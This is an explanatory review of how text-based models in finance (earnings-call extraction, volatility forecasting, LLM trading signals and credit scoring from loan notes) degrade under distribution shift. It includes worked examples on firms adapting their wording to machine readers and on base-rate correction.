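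Aavang and colleagues used four measures, because two people can describe the same figure in different words. Exact F1 gives credit only if the figure and its label match the expert's exactly. Semantic F1 gives partial credit for labels with similar meanings, even if the model attached them to the wrong figures. Match F1 also compares meanings, but only where the model extracted the same figure as the expert. For the fourth measure, another LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged what percentage of the expert's annotations each model found. The table shows some of the results, all out of 100.

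| Model | Exact F1 | Semantic F1 | Match F1 | Expert's annotations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-BERT-Base (trained on filings) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERT-SL1000 (trained on filings) | 0.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Cal-BERT-SL1000 (trained on filings) | 0.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (prompted) | 3.2 | 40.0 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (prompted) | 11.5 | 61.6 | 39.2 | 45.5 |

The five models trained on filings each found less than 1% of the expert's annotations. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google large language model prompted with a few examples, found 45.5%. Gemma's scores show why several measures are useful. Its semantic F1 was high because it often produced sensible labels, but its match F1 was low because it often attached those labels to the wrong figures.

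The near-zero scores exaggerate how badly the filing-trained models perform on calls, because these models must choose from a fixed set of filing tags, while the expert could use any description. Boeing's managers call free cash flow their main financial measure, but it is missing from the tagged filings, so a filing-trained model had no correct tag to choose. The set of labels also affects scores on filings. SEC-BERT-Base had an F1 of 0.84 on one set of filings, 0.24 on another and 0.06 on the researchers' own set, which has thousands of possible labels and includes figures that companies had not tagged.

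The ability to find a figure seems to transfer better than the ability to label it. On the researchers' own filings, BERT-SL1000 marked 97% of the tagged figures as needing some tag, but its F1 for choosing the right tag was 0.14. On the calls, it also extracted some correct numbers with labels that didn't fit. A bank might therefore get some use from such a model for highlighting figures for an analyst, but could not rely on it to fill in a credit spreadsheet automatically.

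The comparison with Gemini also changes several things at once, because Gemini is much larger, was trained on far more kinds of text and can generate its own labels. Isolating the effect of the document type would require a BERT model trained on annotated calls with the same labels, but there are too few annotated calls to train one. The study therefore shows that an extractor trained on filings fails when applied directly to calls, but not how much of the failure comes from spoken language.

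Spoken language creates problems that a model would rarely meet in filings. In 2024 the taxi company Lyft said in a press release that a measure of its profit margin would grow by 500 basis points, or 5 percentage points. On the earnings call, the finance chief gave the figure as 50. Lyft's market value rose by more than $3 billion after the release and fell by about as much after the correction. An analyst on the call mentioned both figures to ask which was right. To interpret his question correctly, a model must recognise that he thinks 500 is wrong and connect his question to the finance chief's answer.

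Companies also differ in how they present results on earnings calls. JPMorgan Chase reads its results aloud in a strict format, and the filing-trained models extracted more from its calls than from others. Boeing's chief executive stated a $10 billion target for free cash flow in 2025 and 2026 but said only that the current year would be within the "guidance range". Llama 3.3 extracted both the target and the phrase "free cash flow" but did not link them. Ten annotated calls are too few to show whether such differences follow industries or just individual companies.

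Standard legal wording within a filing can also distort a model's scores. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, most annual reports have included a certification from the chief executive that contains the words "untrue", "omit" and "fraud". Loughran and McDonald left out exhibits like this one, although including them did not change their main conclusions. If a lender fits a model to the main text of filings and later runs it on whole documents, these words will count toward most companies' scores.

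### Recognising the company

A transcript can also help a model just by identifying the company. *Same Company, Same Signal* (Yu, Liu and He, 2025) examines forecasts of volatility, or how much a share price will move, after an earnings call. It measures volatility as the logarithm of the standard deviation of the share's daily returns over the next 3, 7, 15 or 30 days. A fund might use such a forecast to price options or limit the size of a position.

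Earlier datasets had only one or two calls per company. Yu and colleagues therefore collected 20 quarterly calls from each of 90 American companies, covering 2019 to 2023. They found that each company had its own typical pattern of volatility after earnings. Johnson & Johnson, Visa and Tesla, for example, were clearly different from one another. This suggested a baseline that ignores the transcript completely:

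v̂ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where v₁ to vₙ are the volatilities that followed the company's n earlier calls. The researchers compared this average with models that turn each transcript, or an LLM's summary of it, into a vector and pass it through a small neural network. They also tried two kinds of random vector in place of the transcript. One kind gave every call from the same company the same random vector, which removed everything the managers said but still identified the company. The other gave each call its own random vector, which removed both. The table shows average mean squared errors for 2021 to 2023.

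| Forecast | What it can use | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own past average | Company | 0.252 |
| Best transcript model | Company and content | 0.260 |
| Same random vector for each company | Company | 0.265 |
| Past average of all companies | Neither | 0.307 |
| New random vector for each call | Neither | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with eight examples | Company and content | 0.345 |

The company's own average did best, and the random company vectors did almost as well as the best transcript model. The random vectors also did slightly better than the weakest model built on transcript vectors, which had an error of 0.269. This suggests that the transcript models mostly learnt which company was speaking.

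Two other tests support this conclusion. Yu and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between OpenAI's transcript vectors was 0.90 for calls from the same company and 0.70 across the whole dataset. Forecasts from the models that could identify the company also had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the company's past average volatility. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because a model that correctly assessed business risks would also forecast high volatility for companies that had been volatile before. The result with random vectors is stronger evidence because those vectors contain no information about business risks.

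The margins are small, however. In 2023 alone, the company's own average and the best transcript model had the same error, 0.242. On the older datasets, the company's own average had the lower error, 0.257 against 0.258, but only after the researchers added five years of price history. Volatility is hard to predict even when the company is known. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.252 means a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.65, compared with 1.74 for the average of all companies.

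Earnings calls may still contain useful information. These models reduce an hour of speech to one vector, and most of that hour sounds much like the company's previous call. The new information may be in a few figures and how they compare with investors' expectations. Yu and colleagues recommend extracting those figures and using them directly, which is the task that Aavang and colleagues found so difficult.

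A newly listed company has no past average to use, and the obvious substitute, the average of all companies, had an error about a fifth higher. Results on the three older datasets give some indication of whether a transcript model would do better. In one, the test companies had an average of 1.6 earlier calls in the training data, and vectors of summaries written by Google's Gemini had an error of 0.275, compared with 0.399 for the average of all companies. In the other two, the test companies had fewer than one earlier call on average. The vectors had an error of 0.268 against 0.305 in one of these, and both methods had an error of 0.230 in the other. This is what one would expect if the transcripts helped mainly by identifying companies, but the three datasets also cover different companies and years.

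A transcript model will produce a forecast for a new company, but the user can't tell from the forecast that the company is new to the model. The forecast probably depends on which companies in the training data have similar calls. This may work well enough for a new regional bank if the data includes many others. For the first company from an unfamiliar industry, the closest matches may share little with it beyond a style of presentation. An established company can cause a related problem if it takes on a lot of debt or merges with a competitor. Its calls may sound much the same, so the model may keep forecasting the old level of volatility.

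### Separating a hard industry from an unfamiliar one

Suppose a model has an error of 0.20 on health care news after training on news about financial companies. Part of that error may arise because health care returns are hard for any model to predict. The subtraction that Thomas and colleagues used for years of web text removes this part. If E(A → B) is the error of a model trained on industry A and tested on industry B, the loss from moving is

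E(A → B) − E(B → B)

Both terms need the same test articles, and the two models should have similar amounts of training data.

Sun and colleagues report errors only for models trained on news about financial companies and tested on news about health care companies. Models that used only text had mean squared errors of 0.198 to 0.201, while models with added word-count features had errors of 0.469 to 0.508. They conclude that the models with word-count features generalise better "despite higher error". That could be true if training on financial instead of health care news raised those models' error from 0.45 to 0.47 but doubled the text-only models' error from 0.10 to 0.20. Checking this would require the errors of models trained on health care news, which the paper doesn't report.

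The figures are also doubtful. They are far smaller than the paper's errors for its four economic periods, and the paper doesn't explain why. If returns are in percentages, an error of 0.2 means a typical forecast missed the next day's return by less than half a percentage point, which would be remarkable for individual shares. Another table gives the text-only model's cross-sector error as 0.501 instead of about 0.2, which makes that model worse than the feature-based one. The test therefore provides no usable estimate of how much accuracy is lost between industries.

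Scores by sector are easier to find for prompted LLMs, but they don't measure how well a model fitted to one sector works on another. For *M3FinMeeting*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 600 financial meetings, such as earnings presentations and investor roadshows, in Chinese, English and Japanese. They asked seven LLMs to summarise each meeting, extract its questions and answers, and answer questions about it. GPT-4 scored the results from 0 to 100. The table shows the overall scores of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

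| Sector | Meetings | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13 | 79.2 |
| Energy | 32 | 78.1 |
| Utilities | 8 | 76.4 |
| Information technology | 98 | 73.1 |
| Health care | 47 | 71.6 |
| Communication services | 36 | 71.4 |
| Financials | 49 | 70.4 |
| Materials | 32 | 69.5 |
| Consumer staples | 52 | 69.5 |
| Consumer discretionary | 122 | 68.7 |
| Industrials | 111 | 68.3 |

The 11-point difference between real estate and industrials can't be a loss from moving between industries, because the researchers didn't train GPT-4o on any of them. At most, it shows that meetings in some sectors were easier to summarise and question, and it may only reflect the languages used. GPT-4o scored 82.6 on Japanese meetings, 69.4 on English ones and 68.4 on Chinese ones. If three-quarters of the real estate meetings were in Japanese, language alone would produce a score of about 79. The three highest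 scores also come from some of the smallest groups, and eight utilities meetings are too few to say much about utilities.

Differences in meeting length can also look like industry effects. GPT-3.5 failed completely on utilities because the meetings averaged about 17,300 tokens and the model could process only about 16,000 at a time. Splitting the transcripts into shorter parts might have solved the problem, but a bank that looked only at scores by sector might conclude that GPT-3.5 didn't understand utilities. Zhu and colleagues also found that scores varied less between sectors for GPT-4o and two large Qwen models than for GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. Stronger models may be less sensitive to the industry, or they may just cope better with long meetings and instructions.

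*Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (Tang and Yang, 2024) tested seven models that turn text into vectors. All seven scored lower on a collection of 64 financial datasets than on a general collection, by 0.9 to 8.6 points. But the financial sentences were also longer, averaging 26 tokens rather than 18, so the financial tests may just have been harder. To account for such differences, the paper also compared texts of similar difficulty.

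The researchers measured difficulty in four ways: how often ChatGPT got the answers wrong, how hard the text was to read, how unpredictable its words were, and how far apart grammatically related words were. For each measure, they sorted the datasets into three levels and compared financial with general datasets at the same level. The financial scores were lower every time. A regression on ChatGPT's error rate suggests that the gap also grows with difficulty. At the easiest end, it predicts scores of 0.66 for general text and 0.61 for financial text, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the hardest end, it predicts 0.44 for general text and 0.15 for financial text.

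This is reasonable evidence that the models handled financial text less well than general text. It isn't proof, because two datasets can be equally readable even if annotators disagree much more often about the labels in one of them. Of the four measures, only ChatGPT's error rate would reflect any of that disagreement. Training the same models on financial text and checking whether the gap closed would be a more direct test, because it would supply the missing E(B → B).

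Tang and Yang compare finance with everything else, so their result doesn't measure how much a model's performance drops between, say, banking and health care. Researchers could still use their approach to improve the sector scores for financial meetings by comparing sectors only among meetings in the same language and of similar length. The models that ranked highest on their general tests were not reliably the best on their financial ones. For classification, the rank correlation was −0.80, though with so few models this could be due to chance (p = 0.10). A fund that picks a model from a general leaderboard may therefore not get the best one for financial text, and a bank can't assume that the best model for its existing borrowers will also be the best for a new industry.

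## How firms, borrowers and traders respond to automated reading

A text model can cause the shift that makes it fail. If a score rewards certain wording, borrowers and firms have a reason to adopt it however their business is doing, and the wording becomes less useful for predicting defaults or share price gains. Traders can also weaken a signal by acting on it, even if the text stays the same. There is fairly good evidence that companies adjust their filings to suit the software that reads them, though the measured changes are small. The evidence that ChatGPT has reduced trading profits is much weaker.

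### How a phrase loses its value

In the invented bank's original files, 20 of the 100 companies with the sentence about a fully drawn credit line defaulted, as did 20 of the other 900. Suppose borrowers learn that the bank's model penalises this sentence. Companies in trouble have the most to gain from leaving it out, so 18 of the 20 that will default remove it, compared with 32 of the 80 healthy ones. The sentence now appears in 50 files, and 2 of those companies default. Among the other 950, 38 default. The rate is 4% in both groups, so the sentence no longer helps predict default, even though no company's finances have changed.

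This concept shift happened because the bank took the sentence into account. A test on old files can't reveal it, because borrowers wrote those files before they had any reason to tailor their wording to the model.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, describe the company's side of the problem with a simple model. In essence, software reads a score

s = q + m + e

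where q is the company's true condition, m is the favourable tone that managers add, and e is noise from imperfect machine reading. A higher score raises the share price, but adding tone risks lawsuits and a loss of reputation. If it cost nothing, every company would do it without limit and investors would learn nothing from tone. The costs keep the score partly informative. For a fund that only ranks companies, the problem arises when some add more than others.

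### Company filings after the 2011 word list

Cao and colleagues used the download log of EDGAR, the US regulator's website for company filings, to estimate how many machine readers a company could expect. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day or belonged to a known web crawler. For each new filing, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters.

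A machine download doesn't prove that software scored the text, so the researchers added two other measures: the percentage of a company's shares owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the supply of information technology graduates in the states where its investors were headquartered. Most investors chose those locations before AI mattered to them, which makes it less likely that some feature of the company explains both its investors' AI capacity and its writing.

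Companies whose filings had more machine downloads produced filings that were easier for software to process, for example with tables that a program could separate from the text. A rise of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a rise of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, while other downloads had no clear association with it. This adaptation is harmless and probably useful, but changes in wording are more worrying.

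The publication of the Loughran–McDonald list allowed researchers to test whether companies adapt to automated reading, because managers could look up which words many programs would count as negative. Cao and colleagues compared filings up to 2010 with filings from 2012 onwards. After the list appeared, a company with machine downloads one standard deviation higher cut its use of the listed negative words by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points of all words, or about one negative word in twenty. Across filings generally, "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" were among the words whose use fell the most.

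An existing trend towards more cheerful writing is an unlikely explanation, because companies with many machine readers and those with few moved together until 2011 and diverged only afterwards. Companies also had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis, but the result held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. The researchers also checked the older Harvard list, reasoning that managers writing for software would avoid the new list's words in particular. Use of the Harvard words did not fall, and in one version of the analysis it rose.

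The comparison with the Harvard list is weaker evidence than it looks. Loughran and McDonald found that most of that list's matches are words such as "tax" and "board", which don't become rarer when business improves. If companies with many machine readers also recovered faster, their use of words on the new list would fall, while their use of words on the Harvard list would change little. The parallel movement before 2011 is better evidence, although the starting date is slightly uncertain because drafts of the new list had circulated since 2009.

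Google's release of BERT in 2018 offered a second test. After the release, companies whose investors had more AI capacity reduced the share of sentences that BERT rated negative by more than other companies did. The data exclude 2018 and end in 2019, so they cover only one year after the release. If the result holds up, it suggests that managers can adapt to a model that reads whole sentences, not only to a list of words.

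For lenders, the most important finding may be that companies with large upcoming financing needs cut negative words more than others. Companies in industries with high litigation risk cut them less. In the formula above, m seems largest when a company is about to raise money, which is when a bank or a buyer of new shares relies on the score.

Managers have adapted their speech too. On earnings calls from 2010 to 2016, managers of firms with one standard deviation more machine downloads spoke in a voice that software rated 0.28 standard deviations more positive. Controlling for how far earnings beat forecasts barely changed this result. Luke Ellis, while chief executive of the fund manager Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

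It is harder to say how much information the text has lost. Cao and colleagues mention that scores based on the list predicted returns less well after 2011, which fits the weaker association that Zheng and colleagues found in reports up to 2018. But Cao and colleagues add that signals often fade after publication because investors start trading on them.

The investment firm AllianceBernstein describes a similar experience with earnings calls in an article on Advisor Perspectives. It simulated buying the fifth of large American companies with the most positive calls and selling short the most negative fifth. A dollar invested in 2010 grew to $1.16 by 2023 (about 1.1% a year) using word counts, and to $1.43 (about 2.6% a year) using models that consider context. Even the better signal weakened in the last few years. The firm blames managers' more positive phrasing, but says it has not yet analysed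 the trend in detail.

Companies now write for large language models as well. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives don't want to highlight. Companies can also buy advice on writing for these models. *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), from the filing-services company DFIN, tells clients that analysts increasingly use them to summarise filings and compare risk factors. An article and a vendor's blog are evidence that the practice exists, but not that it is common. Managers who hide bad news from a summariser may not need to avoid any particular word, so a fund that only tracks word frequencies could miss the change.

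### Loan notes rewritten by ChatGPT

AI can also change a lender's text when nobody is trying to influence a score. In their study of the Chinese bank's small-business loans, Wu and colleagues gave each loan officer's note to ChatGPT in February 2023 and asked it to summarise and analyse the factors that supported repayment and those that could lead to default. The notes were for loans made in 2008 and 2009, so neither the officers nor the borrowers could have written with a language model in mind.

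Officers wrote more about borrowers who repaid (210 words on average) than about those who defaulted (164). ChatGPT's rewriting reversed this pattern, with 354 words for borrowers who repaid and 406 for those who defaulted. It also added its own interpretation. In the published example, ChatGPT wrote that the borrower had "a stable social status and some resources", which does not appear in the translated extract from the officer's note.

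Wu and colleagues trained separate default models on the original and the rewritten notes. The table shows results for the models that combine BERT with ordinary credit variables. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.02 because so few borrowers defaulted.

| Input | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve |
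|---|---|---|
| Credit variables only | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| With officers' notes | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| With ChatGPT's versions | 0.710 | 0.099 |

The rewritten notes produced a better overall ranking of borrowers but did much worse on the second measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT removes noise and draws out relevant facts, but also softens the language and hides some of the differences between risky and safe borrowers. Most of the benefit came from ChatGPT's list of reasons for default. With only the reasons for repayment, AUROC was 0.662, slightly below the result for the officers' own notes.

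Both measures depend on only about 18 defaults among the 738 borrowers in the test set. A defaulter at the top of the ranking adds about 1/18, or 0.056, to the area under the precision–recall curve, so two such borrowers could account for the whole difference between 0.203 and 0.099. That would also explain why the rewritten notes did better in simulations that rejected 70 or more applicants, where the exact order at the top matters less. The paper's confidence intervals are only a few thousandths wide, but they describe the average of 5,000 resampled results and don't capture the uncertainty from having so few defaults.

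For a bank with an existing model, the more important result is that some words predicted risk differently in the two kinds of notes. "Repay" and "loan" lowered the predicted risk in the officers' notes but raised it in ChatGPT's versions, where they often appeared in warnings such as "thereby affecting his ability to repay the loan". If officers began using ChatGPT to write up their visits, a model fitted to their old notes might predict lower risk because of these warnings. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on one kind of note and test it on the other, so the size of any loss in accuracy is unknown.

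Borrowers who write their own loan descriptions could also make lending models less reliable. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that used the share of misspelt words, among other features, to predict default. A chatbot corrects spelling for careful and careless borrowers alike, so misspellings will probably stop being a useful predictor.

### When other traders read the same news

A trading signal can become less profitable even if the texts keep their meaning. Suppose a piece of good news should raise a company's share price by 3%. If many investors are slow to understand it, the price might open 2.5% higher and rise by another 0.5% during the day. A fund whose model reads the headline correctly can buy at the opening and earn the 0.5%. If more investors use similar models, the price might open 2.9% higher, leaving only 0.1% to earn, even though the fund's model is as accurate as before.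 A lender could still use the same score, because repayment depends on the company's condition, not on how quickly other people notice it.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) develop this argument formally and offer some evidence for it. They gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked it whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. For news released overnight, they simulated buying the companies with good news at the next market opening and selling short those with bad news. The strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, with about three-quarters of that coming from the short sales. Its Sharpe ratio fell throughout the period.

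| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The standard errors come from a rule of thumb for independent daily returns (1/√T, where T is the number of years of data), not from the paper. The fall from 2022 to 2023 is no larger than its standard error. The fall from the first period to the last is about twice its standard error, but the first period is only three months long.

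The timing doesn't fit especially well either, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after most of the drop from 6.54 to 3.68 had happened. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022 and that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply that year, so adoption could have contributed to the drop before ChatGPT's launch. They call the evidence "suggestive" and accept that changing market conditions may also have contributed.

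Look-ahead bias, which inflates test results when a model has information from after the forecast date, could produce the same pattern. GPT-4's training data officially stopped in September 2021, but if it included some later text, the model would have had an unfair advantage mainly in the first months of the test. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue against this because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the later part of the period. Their argument is only modestly reassuring, since both models have the same official cutoff and might have been trained on the same later text. A stronger test would run the strategy with several models whose cutoffs are years apart. Look-ahead bias would make each model's profits fall after its own cutoff, whereas adoption would reduce all their profits in the same calendar months.

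Lower volatility could also shrink profits, because news moves prices less in a calm market. The Sharpe ratio partly adjusts for this, but comparing the initial price reaction with the later drift is a better check. Both should shrink in a calm year, whereas wider use of automated reading should move part of the drift into the opening price.

Chance is the hardest explanation to rule out. To distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of 2.33 from one of 1.22 by two standard errors, a fund would need about six and a half years of data at each level. Chatbot outages might provide a faster test. If traders who rely on chatbots have removed the drift, some of it should return when the chatbots are down, though funds that run their own models would make this effect harder to detect.

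A more recent test found that some LLM forecasts could still make money. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) asked four AI services to score 35 large Spanish companies each month from April 2025 to January 2026, then simulated buying the top five and selling short the bottom five. Portfolios based on simple questions, such as which stocks to buy, beat the market by an average of 0.35% a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With other prompts, some portfolios beat the market by significant margins. The simple questions may have failed because thousands of other investors were asking them too, or they may never have worked, and ten months of returns are too few to tell which.

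## What is different about lending

Distribution shift is harder to detect in lending than in trading. A fund that trades on a headline usually learns within days whether its forecast was right, but a bank that relies on a loan officer's note may wait a year and a half, and in that time a recession can double the default rate. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Distribution shift matters more in lending, too, because text usually adds only a little to the credit data a bank already has, so a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit.

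### What text adds to credit data

Many early studies used Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer platform where borrowers could describe why they wanted a loan. *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text* (Kriebel and Stitz, 2022) found that even short descriptions improved default predictions, and that averaging word vectors worked about as well as BERT.

In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) fine-tuned BERT to predict default from loan descriptions, using 119,101 Lending Club loans from 2008 to 2014, of which 15.3% ended in default. They then gave BERT's score to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, along with the borrower's income, debts, credit score and other details. Adding the score raised AUROC by only 0.007, from 0.6575 to 0.6644. The researchers shuffled the loans before splitting them, so the training and test loans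 came from the same years, which made the test easier than one on later loans.

Stevenson, Mues and Bravo (2020) ran a much harder test in *The value of text for small business default prediction*. They studied 60,000 loans from a South American lender to very small businesses, each with a loan officer's note in Spanish. They trained their models on 80% of the loans from 2009 to 2013 and tested them on the other 20%, then on loans from 2008 and 2014. The table gives AUROC for BERT with the notes alone, and for the best models with and without the notes.

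| Test loans | Default rate | Average words per note | Notes only | Credit variables | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customers, 2009–2013 | 20.4% | 185 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| New customers, 2008 | 41.9% | 236 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| New customers, 2014 | 20.4% | 37 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Existing customers, 2009–2013 | 11.1% | 197 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Existing customers, 2014 | 11.7% | 81 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

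The notes alone predicted default better than chance in every group but one, but adding them to the credit variables did not improve predictions in any group. In 2014, when the lender changed how officers wrote their notes, the average note about a new customer fell from 185 words to 37, and BERT did no better than chance. The shorter notes are a likely cause, but the models without text also got much worse that year, so the borrowers or the economy had probably changed as well.

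Even the length of a note can predict opposite outcomes at different lenders. The South American officers tended to write more about borrowers who later defaulted, perhaps because they spent more words on loans that worried them. At the Chinese bank whose notes Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite, officers wrote more about borrowers who repaid. A model that learnt from the South American notes to treat length as a sign of default would be wrong at the Chinese bank.

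More recent work uses other kinds of text. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026) started with coded credit-bureau records for about one million Canadians. Software translated the codes into plain English, and versions of FinBERT turned the English text into vectors for a model that predicts default. The model's AUROC was 3.63% below the AUROC of about 0.8 for the bureau's own credit score. The method is attractive because lenders no longer have to pay the bureau for ready-made variables. *LendNova* included an out-of-time test, but its applications came at most seven months after the training data, all within 2018.

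The largest gain comes from Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper on climate and text, which covers 4,172 loans to Chinese farm businesses. With BERT, adding officers' notes to the credit variables raised AUROC from 0.609 to 0.681, and adding a year of local weather data raised it further to 0.747. But only 64 borrowers defaulted, about 19 of them in the test set, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07.

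The researchers split the loans at random, so that test was not out of time either. Farms that borrowed in the same month and are near the same weather station have identical weather data, so the same flood could appear in both the training and the test set. A model could learn that borrowers in one district did badly after a particular flood, which wouldn't help it much with next year's weather.

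Notes may well help a lender more when it has little other information about its borrowers. The South American lender's credit variables had an AUROC of 0.86, while the Chinese bank's reached only 0.61. The results therefore don't necessarily mean that text only seems to help in small, randomly split datasets.

### Waiting for defaults

Stevenson and colleagues count a borrower as a defaulter if a payment falls 90 days overdue within 18 months. Shamsi and colleagues also use an 18-month window and include debts that the lender has written off.

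If a bank fits a model in January 2026 using an 18-month window, the newest loans it can use date from July 2024. If it keeps the model for two years, it will assess applicants in January 2028 using a link between text and default that is at least three and a half years old. A fund that forecasts next-day returns can update its link between text and returns every month, as He and colleagues did in their tests of older language models.

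Because of the delay, a lender also takes longer to discover that its model has failed. The South American lender could have seen in early 2014 that its notes had become shorter, but it would not have had full outcomes for its January 2014 loans until July 2015. By then it could have approved another year and a half of loans with the same model.

A bank can evaluate a model sooner by counting defaults over a shorter window, but it is then measuring a different outcome. Marín (2025), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Robust Out-of-Time Credit Scoring*, compared two models that don't use text on American mortgages from after the training period. With a 12-month window, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.80 and XGBoost had 0.61. With a 60-month window, the scores were 0.70 and 0.67. A lender that judged the models on first-year defaults would have greatly overestimated the difference between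 them over 60 months.

Unfinished loans cause another problem. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo kept only loans that borrowers had either repaid in full or defaulted on, which is common practice. Suppose a bank made 100 three-year loans 18 months ago. Eight borrowers have defaulted, 12 have repaid early and 80 are still paying. If the bank drops the unfinished loans, its default rate appears to be 40%, although the final figure may be closer to 12%. A model trained on this data could learn to treat any wording that has recently become common as a sign of default. The effect is probably small in the Lending Club study, because the descriptions stop in 2014 and the data continue to 2018.

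### No outcomes for refused applicants

A bank observes repayment only for the people it lends to. If its loan officers already use the text in their lending decisions, the text can look useless for predicting repayment in the bank's own data.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 200 of their files mention missed payments. If the bank lent to all 200, 60 would default. Loan officers approve only the 50 of these who have a guarantor, and 2 of those default. The officers also approve the other 800 applicants, of whom 32 default. The default rate is 4% in both groups of approved borrowers, so a model trained on these loans would give missed payments no weight in predicting default.

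If the bank then replaces its officers with the model, it will approve all 200 applicants with missed payments, and 30% of them will default. The bank has changed the link between text and default among its borrowers by changing who gets a loan, even though the applicants and their files are the same. Testing the model on held-out loans, even from a later year, would not have revealed the problem, because the officers had chosen those borrowers too.

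Something like this may explain the results of *Description-text related soft information in peer-to-peer lending* (2015), which covers two European platforms. Spelling mistakes, text length and emotive words were related to whether a loan got funded, but text hardly predicted default among funded loans. Lenders may have already used whatever information the text contained, or they may have reacted to details that had no bearing on default. Data on funded loans alone can't distinguish these explanations.

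Most of the evidence on text in lending lacks outcomes for people who did not receive credit. Lending Club's data contain only approved loans, and the Canadian data give outcomes only for people who opened a credit card. One remedy is for a bank to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but it has to accept the extra losses.

### When the default rate changes

Default rates rise in recessions and fall in recoveries. If failing and healthy borrowers each write as they did before, this is label shift, and a bank can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Let p be the model's probability of default for an applicant, π the default rate in the training data and π′ the new default rate. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

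p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In other words, the bank multiplies the applicant's odds of default by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. Suppose it fitted the model when 5% of borrowers defaulted, and the rate has since risen to 10%. The base odds have risen from 0.053 to 0.111, a factor of 2.11. If the model gives an applicant a 10% chance of default, the applicant's odds are 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 2.11 gives 0.235, which is a probability of 19%.

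Now suppose the bank approves anyone whose predicted probability of default is at most 10%, which is its break-even point if a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns. After the default rate doubles, an applicant at that limit has a true risk of 19%, and the bank can expect to lose about 90% of what a repaid loan would have earned. To keep the true limit at 10%, the bank has to lower the limit on the model's uncorrected output to 5%. If it keeps the old limit, it will still approve applicants with predictions between 5% and 10%, and it can expect to lose money on them.

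The change at the South American lender was of similar size. New customers' default rate was 20.6% in the training data and 41.9% in 2008. If only the base rate differed, a 2008 borrower whom the model gave a 20% chance of default actually had about a 41% chance. AUROC, still 0.82 for the best models, does not reflect this difference. Stevenson and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But they weight defaulters and non-defaulters equally, so a change in the base rate alone does not affect the score. A bank would need the unweighted score to check its probabilities.

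Developers can also create a base-rate error themselves by giving defaults extra weight in training, which they often do because defaults are rare. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo did this, and their BERT model typically gave repaid loans a score of about 0.5, even though only 15% of all loans defaulted. XGBoost can still use this score as an input, but a bank that read it as the probability of default would refuse almost everybody. If the weights made the two outcomes count equally, the formula above converts a score of 0.5 into a probability of 15%.

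The correction needs the new default rate, which the bank won't know for 18 months. Until then, the bank has to estimate the rate from early missed payments or an economic forecast. If it estimates 7% and the true rate is 10%, it will put the risk for the applicant in the example at 14% instead of 19%. That is still closer than the uncorrected prediction of 10%.

Concept shift is a more serious problem for this method. In the invented bank's concept-shift case, the default rate among companies with the credit-line sentence fell from 20% to 2%, while total defaults stayed the same. The formula therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the model still predicts 20%. If a recession then doubles the default rate in every group, these companies' true risk rises to 4%, but the correction raises the prediction from 20% to 34%. The model ranks borrowers in the wrong order, and the correction can't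 fix that because it applies the same multiplier to all of them.

Recessions probably cause some concept shift of this kind. In good years, many of the businesses that fail are badly run, and a loan officer may notice this. In a recession, well-run businesses fail because they lose their customers, and the loan officer's notes on them may read much like the notes on businesses that survive.

### Errors that fall on some borrowers more than others

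A correction that is right on average can be wrong for every region. Suppose floods raise the default rate from 5% to 15% in one half of the country while it stays at 5% in the other, so the overall rate doubles to 10%. The table shows what happens to two applicants if the bank applies the same correction everywhere and still approves risks of up to 10%.

| Model's original prediction | After the national correction | True risk, flooded half | True risk, dry half | Decision |
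|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 12% | 4% | Approve |
| 7% | 14% | 20% | 7% | Refuse |

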